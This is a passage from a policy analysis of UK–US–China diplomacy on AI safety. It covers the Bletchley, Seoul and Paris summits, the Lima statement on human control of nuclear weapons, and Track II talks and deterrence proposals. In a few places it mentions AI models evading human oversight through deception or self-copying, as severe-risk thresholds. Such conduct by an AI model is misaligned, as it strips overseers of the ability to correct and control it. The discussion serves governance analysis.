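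Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit in May 2024, and China again took part in only some of it. Leaders met online on 21 May without China. The governments at that session were the same ones behind the Bletchley testing agreement, which they built on in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). China joined the ministers in person the next day, and a participant list from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2024) also includes the Chinese company Tencent.

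This time China did not sign. The ministerial statement that 27 countries and the European Union endorsed was more specific than the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories agreed to work out shared thresholds at which a model's abilities would pose "severe risks", according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Examples included a model that could help terrorists make biological weapons and one that could evade human oversight by deception or by copying itself. The announcement noted that China had engaged in the discussion and looked forward to "continued engagement".

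China gave no public reason for not signing in Seoul. It may have objected to the thresholds, or to a text that others had largely drafted. Brazil and Ireland had also joined the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign in Seoul, so an absence did not always mean a dispute. One Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, joined the voluntary safety commitments that 16 companies made in Seoul. The companies promised to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models, which was more than the Chinese government had accepted.

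In November 2024, government institutes for testing AI formed an international network in San Francisco. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China had no single equivalent institute at the time, which was a practical obstacle to joining, but the network also grew out of the Seoul statement, which came from a meeting that had excluded China. Chinese institutions presented a joint counterpart in Paris three months later, but China still did not become a member of the network.

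### The Labour government and the Paris summit

Labour won the election of July 2024 and Keir Starmer became prime minister. The party had promised in its manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Two years later, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Oli Ritchie was still asking the government to keep that promise. Labour also wanted warmer relations with China than it had inherited from the Conservatives. David Lammy, the new foreign secretary, went to Beijing within four months of the election.

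At the third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain and the United States refused to sign. A British government spokesperson said that ministers agreed with much of the text but felt it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. Starmer's office denied that Britain was following the United States.

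The British explanation is consistent with the texts Britain had promoted at Bletchley and Seoul, which covered catastrophic misuse and loss of control. The Paris statement gave these subjects much less space. But the statement was not binding, and Britain could have signed it and said that it wanted more. Starmer was also trying to stay on good terms with the new Trump administration, so the American position probably played some part. Neither explanation has much to do with China, and the British government did not cite China's signature as a reason to withhold its own.

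Three days later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute had studied weapons and cyberattacks from the start, so the change was partly presentational. But its remaining subjects are mostly those on which Britain would least like to exchange methods with China.

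The table shows how far China and Britain took part in the same agreements up to that point.

| Date | Agreement or project | China | United Kingdom | Kind of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | Shared declaration |
| 2 November 2023 | Statement on safety testing | Not a party | Party | Exchange of testing methods |
| From November 2023 | International AI Safety Report | On the advisory panel | Commissioned it | Joint review of mostly public research |
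| 21 May 2024 | Seoul statement on safety science | Not a party | Party | Exchange of testing methods |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Joined the talks, did not sign | Signed | Shared declaration, with thresholds to follow |
| November 2024 | Network of AI safety institutes | Not a member | Member | Exchange of testing methods |
| 11 February 2025 | Paris statement | Signed | Did not sign | Shared declaration |

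Both Conservative and Labour ministers were willing to discuss the risks of AI with China, but they developed tests with allies.

### Contacts with Beijing in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Lammy, by then deputy prime minister, spoke for Britain in a UN Security Council debate on AI. Bengio told the same meeting that countries that do not trust one another need better verification technology, as they had for nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). The next day, Lammy told the General Assembly that "only by cooperation together" could the world set AI on the right course. The remark, recorded in the United Nations' *UNGA80 / UNITED KINGDOM* (2025), does not commit Britain to any specific action.

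In April 2026, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said Britain would work with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada to help shape a technology that the United States and China dominate (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Other governments had become interested in the AI Security Institute after it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and found that the model could exploit security weaknesses.

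Yvette Cooper, Lammy's successor as foreign secretary, made the fullest British case for including China while visiting the country in June 2026. She wanted "global standards on AI security and safety involving the UN", according to Newswav's *Yvette Cooper says she raised Jimmy Lai case during China trip*. She cited nuclear security as the precedent, because Britain had worked with China on nuclear standards despite "differences of view". Her comparison is better than Altman's with the IAEA as an inspector of other countries, because nuclear security standards concern how each state guards its own material. A state can follow them without opening its weapons programme to a rival.

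Cooper's delegation carried disposable phones because of concern about Chinese espionage, according to Newswav's *Cooper says UK and China have 'shared interest'*. Critics at home wanted a harder line on China's treatment of the Uighurs and the imprisonment of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. Cooper accused them of "cancel culture" in foreign policy, according to Alliance News' *UK's Cooper in Beijing defends warming relations towards China* (2026). In an essay the next month, she again called for global rules on AI but expected less help from Washington, which she thought was giving up its role as a global referee. The Next Web's *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' and calls for global rules* pointed out that shared rules are hardest to agree on when Washington steps back from that role.

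Starmer resigned on 22 June. Andy Burnham replaced him in July and made Ed Miliband foreign secretary. Within days Miliband met his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, in Manila. In *Wang Yi Meets with British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that China welcomed a British assurance that policy towards China would keep its "continuity and stability".

### Burnham's plan for the G20

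Burnham took office with little power over the companies that build frontier models but with some influence. In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) write that the AI Security Institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. They advise Burnham to use the institute's expertise and British chip and AI companies to bargain with the United States and China for access to their technology.

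That advice is easier to follow with the United States than with China. American companies let the institute test their models early because they trust it, and they might stop if they thought its methods or findings could reach Chinese competitors. Britain could still share with China its general experience of organising tests, or test Chinese models itself.

On 22 September 2026, Burnham told the UN General Assembly that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He wanted common global principles and standards to secure transparency, access and safe development, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026), a Danish report of the speech. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that he was presenting Britain as an honest broker. An honest broker has to be acceptable to both sides,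 whereas in February 2025 Britain had joined the United States in not signing a text that China signed.

Burnham gave more detail on 30 November. His proposed "Manchester Compact" would call for incident reporting, independent safety checks and people remaining able to intervene in AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Human intervention needs only a shared declaration. Incident reporting might also be achievable, since the United States and China had already agreed on an incident channel between them.

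The safety checks are harder to classify. China could join without learning any British or American methods if each country appointed its own checkers and published a summary. But if a pass in Shanghai had to mean the same as a pass in London, the countries would have to exchange testing methods. Britain has not exchanged testing methods with China under any of the agreements since Bletchley.

Ministers had not publicly settled these points by early December. When the Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins asked which aspects of AI security the presidency would cover, the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore promised that full details would follow the G20 summit in Miami, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government also intends to seek international agreement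 before introducing a dedicated AI law. If the government keeps to that order, the United States and China could delay Britain's legislation by refusing to agree.

The White House opposes global governance of AI, as EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026) noted in October. China is building a rival institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xi promised in July that it would spread the benefits of AI across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). By Brookings' count, 29 countries have signed the agreement to establish it.

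Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes Burnham's plan as a "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition could start without the US or China. But Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both. That seems right for preventing a loss of control, because a pact without them would not cover the companies that build the most capable models. At Bletchley, Sunak got China to sign a declaration and agreed testing with allies the next day. Burnham could try the same at the G20, but that would produce a global declaration and an allied testing scheme, and Britain has had both since 2023.

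### Was it right to include China?

Sunak's argument for including China rested partly on a prediction about its progress in AI. In November 2023 the chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu still lagged behind ChatGPT. Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of Chinese technology at George Washington University, told Henshall that this could change soon because Chinese companies were investing heavily. By 2026 even Altman said Chinese companies were near the frontier in some fields. Rules that excluded China would now leave out a great deal of advanced AI development, though they would have left out little in 2023.

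Robert Trager of the University of Oxford credited Britain with creating "a continuing forum for broad engagement" instead of another G7, in remarks published after the summit (University of Oxford, 2023). He also pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons while on bad terms. The forum did continue, and China attended the next two summits, in Seoul and Paris. China did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul, and Britain and the United States did not sign the Paris statement, but all three endorsed the declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

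Truss's main objection was that "no reasonable person" would expect China to abide by what it agreed. The declaration is a poor test of this claim because it contains almost no commitments that a government could clearly break. Sihao Huang, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, offered some support for Truss's view when he told Henshall that China's surveillance research was "perhaps somewhat counter" to values it endorses in international agreements. The Bletchley signatories recognised the need to protect human rights and privacy. This gives reason to doubt that China takes every line of the text seriously, but it is not evidence about China's conduct on biological weapons or loss of control, where its interests are closer to Britain's.

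Seely welcomed the invitation but feared that China would "see what everyone is up to, and then do their own thing". China has acted independently in setting up its new organisation. But the summit did not prompt Xi's governance initiative, which he had announced two weeks before Bletchley, and Britain limited what the delegation could learn by keeping China out of the testing agreement.

Drexel's objection is harder to dismiss. He reported that American diplomats often find that China puts its wider contest with the United States ahead of shared problems such as climate change, and he doubted that AI would be different while Washington was waging "something close to economic war" through chip controls. China's refusal to sign in Seoul is consistent with this, although nobody has shown that the contest was the reason. If Drexel is right, Britain can do little about it, since it controls neither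 the chips nor American policy. That is a reason to expect modest results from inviting China, but the invitation did Britain little harm beyond causing a quarrel within the governing party, because Britain had not offered China anything sensitive.

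## The Biden–Xi talks and the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

On 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Between these two dates, American and Chinese officials held one formal meeting on AI, in Geneva, and each government backed the other's AI resolution at the United Nations. Of the six kinds of cooperation, the Biden administration tried only two with China, official dialogue and shared declarations.

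### Woodside

Shortly before the summit, Patrick, Magnier and Wang, in *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, cited unnamed sources who expected the presidents to rule out AI in armed drones and in the control of nuclear warheads. The presidents made no such pledge. The White House's official summary, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), has one sentence on AI, about the need to address the risks of advanced systems through government talks. The Washington Times (2023) reported that even this drew complaints from critics in the US who thought the Chinese government could not be trusted.

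Matt Sheehan called the result modest in his part of Huang, Kardon and Sheehan's *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (2023). He advised Washington to work out which Chinese agencies it was dealing with, because they were competing to lead on AI. The internet regulator had written the domestic rules, but the science ministry had led the delegation to the Bletchley summit. He also wanted the two countries to compare practices before negotiating anything binding, since their own regulations would do more than a bilateral agreement to change how companies build models.

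### Geneva and the UN resolutions

US officials set narrow terms for the Geneva meeting of 14 May 2024. One told reporters that the talks were not about "any form of technical collaboration", which therefore ruled out sharing alignment techniques, and that American technology restrictions were "not up for negotiation", according to Martina and Hunnicutt, in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. An official explained in Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) that the aim was to exchange views on technical risks, without seeking a particular result.

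In the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) describe the two delegations as mismatched. They say the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted into politics and trade.

The lists of participants support a milder version of this. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the American side was led by Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology and national security at the White House, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, according to Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI*. Yang's job was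 relations with the United States rather than technology, but China also sent officials who knew the subject, from its science and industry ministries and its internet regulator. Neither government listed anyone from an AI laboratory.

The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese protested against US restrictions and said the United Nations should take the lead in governing the technology. The meeting produced no decisions and no joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, conceded in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026, first published in 2025) that the meeting had no significant results. He said the two sides had nonetheless identified critical risks that needed further work, but he did not name them.

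MacCarthy and Schonander also write that the Geneva meeting focused on military uses of AI, but neither government's summary mentions military uses. RBC-Ukraine's *Biden and Xi agree* (2024), which draws on Reuters, reported that the meeting did not address nuclear decisions. The nuclear statement therefore probably came from other contacts, such as Sullivan's meetings with Wang Yi.

Sullivan visited Beijing that August and told reporters that the two sides were working towards another round of AI talks, according to the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) records that they agreed to hold it "at an appropriate time". No second round had taken place when Biden left office.

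The two governments had more success at the UN General Assembly, where they co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI. The Assembly adopted the American resolution, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, in March 2024. It covered only non-military systems. The Chinese resolution, adopted in July, was about helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. The resolutions are not binding, but China co-sponsored the American one two months before the Geneva meeting, which suggests that the stiffness of that meeting did not come from an unwillingness to discuss AI safety.

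### What the two governments wrote in Lima

The US and Chinese governments published separate accounts of Biden and Xi's meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, and the two leaders did not sign a joint document. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English version of *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has the same wording except that the verb is "stressed".

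The difference in verbs is probably insignificant, because a Chinese spokesperson used "affirmed" less than four hours later in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). The first Chinese text also left out two points in the American readout, that the presidents wanted to address the risks of AI systems and that they wanted to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible" way. The spokesperson's overview included both, so anyone who compared only the two main readouts would wrongly conclude that China had rejected them.

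| Text | Nuclear decision | Risks of AI systems | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House readout | "Affirmed" the need for human control | Included | Included |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, main readout | "Stressed" the same need | Left out | Left out |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, spokesperson's overview | "Affirmed" the same need | Included | Included |

The clause on nuclear weapons does not mention AI in any of the three texts, so the link to AI comes from the surrounding text. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made the link explicit in English by adding "instead of AI". The Chinese-language report by Han and Yang, also of Xinhua, does not include those words. Read literally, the official wording is slightly broader than Xinhua's English version, because it would also exclude a simple automatic trigger, without AI,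 that launched missiles whenever sensors detected an attack.

### What "human control" leaves open

The United States had already stated a broader policy in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, where it committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. That includes the steps that lead up to the decision and the steps that carry it out, while the Lima wording covers only the decision.

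A government could use one AI model to judge whether satellite signals show incoming missiles and another to rank targets for a retaliatory strike. The results could go to a leader who has ten minutes to act and no other information. If the leader approved the first option on the screen, a human would have made the decision, and the government would have kept to the Lima statement. The 2022 American wording would also require people to take part in the warning and the targeting, because both inform the decision. Even then, an officer who merely passed on the model's output might count as being in the loop.

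It is also unclear whether the Lima agreement covers carrying out a launch order. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US general, describes the agreement as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or executing a launch. Both presidents may well have meant this, but neither government wrote anything about execution.

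The presidents agreed only to be prudent and responsible about conventional weapons. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, had predicted the difficulty a year earlier in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023), saying that shared interests become "a little murkier" outside the nuclear field. The two countries don't agree on what to restrict. China tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can shut it off after launch, which excludes almost anything an army would want to build. This disagreement also affects nuclear safety, because an autonomous conventional weapon that struck a missile base or command centre could start a nuclear crisis in which a leader has ten minutes to decide.

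The statement has no provision for verification. To check compliance, an inspector would need to examine the software of a nuclear command system, which is among a state's most closely guarded secrets, and the state could change the software after the inspector left. Sullivan acknowledges that counting algorithms and working out everything they can do is much harder than counting missiles and warheads, which have signatures the other side can detect.

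### What was new

WUTC (2024), an American public radio station, reported that the Lima statement was the first time China had made this commitment. The United States had made it in 2022, as had Britain and France, and a commission set up by the US Congress had recommended seeking similar pledges from China and Russia. Torode (2024) reported in *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI* that on 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly asked both countries to match the US commitment, calling it "an extremely important norm of responsible behavior".

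Other governments had also found the pledge difficult. In February 2023 the State Department included it in a declaration on military AI that it was asking other countries to endorse, but by November it had removed the passage. Bonnie Jenkins, the ambassador responsible for arms control, told reporters that many governments welcomed the pledge but that it risked becoming a "stumbling block" for others, Breaking Defense reported.

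Two months before the Lima meeting, China had declined to endorse similar language at a conference on military AI in Seoul (separate from that May's AI summit). When a reporter asked Sullivan what had changed, he would not speak for the Chinese and said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

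Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense in 2023 that China was trying to counterbalance American efforts to set standards for military AI, and that it often resisted endorsing "responsible" practices because it considered the word politically charged. In Lima, China accepted the word in a sentence about military AI. The setting may have made a difference, because Xi was speaking there as Biden's equal, whereas at a multilateral conference China would have been one of many countries endorsing a text that Washington and its allies favoured. No Chinese official has confirmed this explanation.

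### What the negotiators negotiated

MacCarthy and Schonander believe that the US and Chinese governments each already thought it wise, for their own reasons, to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and that neither made its restraint depend on the other's. In their account, the negotiators had to settle only when and in what context the presidents would say so.

Sullivan gives a quite different account. He writes that the statement took "more than a year of negotiation", so work on it began before Woodside, which lends some support to the press reports that a pledge was close at that time. He says it took so long because the Chinese were inherently sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and because Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China would be separating itself from Russia by agreeing. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* also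 mentions that China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind for months.

Both accounts could be true. China could have been certain that it would never let a machine launch its missiles and still have spent a year deciding whether to say so alongside an American president. Sullivan's two reasons both concern the politics of making the statement, and neither suggests that China wanted to automate its nuclear forces. But MacCarthy and Schonander offer no direct evidence of what Chinese policy was before Lima, and China had published no commitment like the American one. Sullivan also has an interest in presenting the result as hard-won. The Brookings account of China's policy is more plausible, because it is hard to see why Chinese leaders would want to give up control of their own arsenal.

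### Why Biden's officials wanted talks and chip controls

Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. But he worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything in those spaces", and he thought they had to "start somewhere". On this view, the statement could be an easy first agreement, because its main purpose was to make later ones possible.

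Sullivan presented the talks as part of a broader policy he called managed competition. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), he says the administration accepted that competing with China would cause friction, and so needed constant senior-level diplomacy to stop it turning into conflict. He did not expect the diplomacy to end the rivalry. The notes to a 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, describe him as sceptical of grand bargains and say he sees competition with China as a "chronic condition".

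In the same interview, Sullivan sorted the questions AI raises into security, economic, social and existential ones, and called the existential questions "too imponderable at the moment". He insisted that he took them seriously but preferred to work on problems he could describe concretely. This may help explain why the administration's one specific agreement with China was about nuclear command, a subject diplomats have handled for decades, rather than losing control of a future AI system. By late 2025, his case for new talks included misaligned AI, although he described it as a more distant risk than terrorism or military accidents.

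Chip controls were the other main part of the policy. Sullivan had said in September 2022 that the United States must keep "as large a lead as possible" in certain technologies. He told The Wire China that he meant computing power above all, and that limiting China to chips one generation behind the best was not enough. He described the controls as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies with military uses and ordinary trade in the rest.

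Xi rejected this description when he met Biden in Lima, saying that a major country should not pursue small yards and high fences. MPR News (2024) reported that he specifically criticized the export controls. Xi also named China's right to development as one of four red lines. Sullivan replied, in effect, that the controls covered a very small fraction of trade and would stay.

Sullivan has since argued that keeping US technology restrictions to a "small yard" helped diplomacy because it showed China that the United States could have gone further and chose not to, which gave China a reason to moderate its retaliation. He points out that China answered the semiconductor controls with restrictions on materials such as gallium and germanium, which he considered manageable. This is his interpretation, and China may have held back for other reasons, such as a slowing economy or a wish to build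 up its leverage over rare earths first.

The Biden administration's record shows that a government can restrict chips and still get a dialogue and a declaration. Washington tightened its chip controls in October 2023, and Xi agreed to AI talks the next month. The controls were still in force when he endorsed the nuclear statement in Lima, and Washington extended them again 16 days later, on 2 December 2024. They did affect the talks, since China used part of the only Geneva meeting to protest against them. The administration also never asked China for anything that the controls would have made awkward, such as an exchange of testing methods, so it remains unclear whether China would accept deeper cooperation with the controls in place.

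Sullivan never treated the two aims as alternatives. Three days before he left office, he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that the next few years would determine both whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America won the race.

### A symbol or a usable model

There is a good case that the statement was mostly symbolic. In May 2024 Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security had called human control of nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear" (Keaten, 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*). Wang thought that "even the craziest dictator" could probably agree to it. If MacCarthy and Schonander are right that both governments already favoured the policy, the statement did not change either country's launch procedures. Sullivan answers that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit", but that is about how hard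 the statement was to get and doesn't show that it was worth much.

MacCarthy and Schonander are more hopeful. They suggest that the Lima statement might be a model for later understandings, in which each country adopts a restraint because it wants to and the two then announce it jointly. Neither would have to trade concessions, and verification would matter less because neither would expect to gain by cheating.

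Whether the Lima model suits an agreement depends on what each government would do without one. It would work for a promise to keep AI from helping terrorists build biological weapons, because both governments want that whatever the other does. A cap on the computing power used to train AI is a poor fit, because each country would gain an advantage by breaking the cap while the other kept to it. AI in early warning falls somewhere in between, because a government might prefer to have people check every alarm but fear that a rival with a faster system would leave it no time to do so. A joint declaration could reassure that government only if it believed the rival, and the Lima model includes no way to check.

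Sullivan hoped the statement would be a foundation, but it had fallen short of that by the time he wrote his essay in late 2025. He had admitted in Lima that he had "no assurances of any kind" from the incoming Trump administration. Digital Watch's *Biden and Xi reach agreement to restrict AI in nuclear weapons decisions* repeated Reuters' assessment that nobody knew whether more talks or action would follow. Official talks on AI then lapsed until 2026, when Trump and Xi also discussed human control over military decisions more generally.

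The gap is due more to the change of president than to any flaw in the wording. The two countries could still extend the wording without new inspections. The United States could ask China to extend human control from "the decision" to use nuclear weapons to everything critical to "informing and executing" that decision, a standard the United States set for itself in 2022. China's answer would show whether it is willing to restrict AI in early warning and targeting, where a military might want to use it.

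## Former officials and executives who call for US–China AI arms control

A month before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison urged them to discuss "AI arms control" privately there. Kissinger had negotiated with the Soviet Union as US national security adviser and secretary of state, and Allison is a Harvard political scientist who has worked in the Pentagon. They used "arms control" to mean limits, tacit or written, that rivals accept to avoid a catastrophe for both.

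### Kissinger and Allison's argument

In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), published in Foreign Affairs, Kissinger and Allison claimed that only the United States and China could train the most sophisticated models, and that this gave the two governments a short period to agree on guidelines. Nobody could be certain about the risks, but after two years of discussions with technology leaders, Kissinger and Allison thought the risks were serious enough to act on.

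They drew their main lesson from the Cold War. Even while racing to build nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep them from other states and terrorists, so each told the other how it guarded its arsenal. The two countries also stopped testing in the atmosphere. In 1972 they limited missile defences, because a country that fears an imminent attack may strike first.

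Kissinger and Allison also took a warning from the Soviet Union's refusal of a 1946 US proposal to give a UN authority sole possession of atomic weapons. They thought Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause and the psychologist Gary Marcus's call for a world regulator would fail for the same reason, because both asked leading states to give up sovereignty. They wrote that no great power had ever forgone a technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. That claim is too strong, since the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. But the Soviet Union secretly kept making them after both countries had signed a ban, so the exception does little to show that restraint is safe.

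They proposed starting modestly, with official dialogue, and treated verified limits as a distant possibility. Biden and Xi would each explain how he saw the risks, what his government was doing about them and how it kept its companies from exporting those risks. A group of American and Chinese scientists would advise on the next round. Later, governments would negotiate an international framework and an agency like the IAEA. The agency is hard to reconcile with their dismissal of the regulator Marcus proposed, unless, like the IAEA, it would leave the leading powers' own programmes largely alone.

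A tribute from Peking University partly credits Kissinger and Allison for the Woodside agreement on AI talks, noting that Kissinger had offered to coordinate the American side of unofficial talks just over a month before the agreement. He had also visited Beijing for the last time in July 2023, aged 100, and met Xi. But the two governments were already repairing relations. The BBC's *Xi Jinping meets Henry Kissinger as US seeks to defrost China ties* describes China welcoming several senior US officials within a few weeks that summer.

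Kissinger also had a business interest in good relations with China. A commentary in Foreign Policy argued that he resisted a harder line because his corporate clients valued his access to world leaders. But he had already favoured accommodation with both Moscow and Beijing while in office, years before he had clients.

### Unofficial talks

Kissinger, who died in November 2023, had long experience of Track II dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between experts or former officials of two countries. According to Beijing Review (2023), he co-chaired the first high-level Track II dialogue between the United States and China in 2009. Unofficial talks on AI began before his essay, as the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says that this dialogue has survived because of mutual interest rather than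 trust, and that it can explore subjects before the governments have settled their positions.

DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes another channel, a meeting of experts with close government ties at about the time of the official Geneva talks. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of an eighth round of talks, held in Beijing, where former officials discussed semiconductors and other subjects.

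In September 2026, two participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue published proposals that would fill some of the gaps in the Lima statement. Together, the proposals would amount to a shared declaration and incident notification. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that the United States and China let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the term for different degrees of automation. He also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents.

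According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report, neither government had publicly endorsed the proposed safeguards. The report also includes a serious objection from Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who says Chinese officials may need days to agree on a response. They refused to answer American calls after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Two automated cyber systems could exchange attacks within minutes, so a hotline would help only if the person answering it had authority to speak before the leadership had settled its position.

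Several former officials argued for US–China AI talks in 2026. Julian Gewirtz, who served in the Biden administration, and Matt Sheehan wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026) that the two countries were not ready to slow down but had plenty to discuss. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials think safety talks reveal China's advances and vulnerabilities. The US would gain this information even if China kept none of its promises, but Chinese officials who hear the argument have a reason to say less. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February, according to the newsletter aisafetychina.

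### Eric Schmidt: deterrence, competition and cooperation

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, co-wrote books on AI with Kissinger and chaired a congressional commission on the subject. At an Aspen Security Forum some years ago, he suggested a treaty with China on "AI surprises", similar to the early Cold War understanding about weapons tests. *Eric Schmidt calls for superpowers to adopt a Cold War approach* (AI Business) quotes him as asking, "Who do we call?" This was an early proposal for something like an incident channel.

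He made a more elaborate proposal in March 2025 with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that China would have reason to sabotage an American project to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. If the project succeeded, China would be at America's mercy, and if the Americans lost control of the system, China would be in danger too. The United States would have the same reasons to sabotage a Chinese project.

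Sabotage could begin with spying and corrupted training data, move on to cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and end with missile strikes. A government that expected this would not try to gain dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers, and they think the US and China are already in this position.

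"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects a voluntary halt, because armies want the dangerous capabilities and nobody could check that a rival had stopped. It also rejects a US government crash programme to get there first. Under its plan, the two countries would cooperate by making clear which acts count as escalation, building data centres away from cities and allowing inspections that distinguish ordinary AI services from threatening projects. An AI inspector might report only whether a site was complying, without revealing the owner's secrets. The threat of sabotage would give both countries a reason to accept these verified limits.

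*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that such deterrence threatens military escalation. If companies learned to protect their projects against hackers, missiles would be the only threat left. Another difficulty is that Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be well known, so that nobody misreads an attack, but also recommend covert attacks that look like ordinary bugs. A Chinese laboratory whose training run failed could not tell an ordinary bug from American sabotage. If its government asked about the failure through the incident channel, the question might go to the government that caused it.

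Four months later Schmidt spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Yicai's *Google Ex-CEO Eric Schmidt Urges Global Cooperation on AI Rules* (2025) reported him as saying that governments needed a clear consensus on whether AI may control weapons, copy itself or learn autonomously. Zhang (2025) reported that he also urged the two countries to maintain dialogue and research collaboration. The consensus would need a shared declaration, and the collaboration might extend to sharing alignment techniques, though he did not say what the researchers should share.

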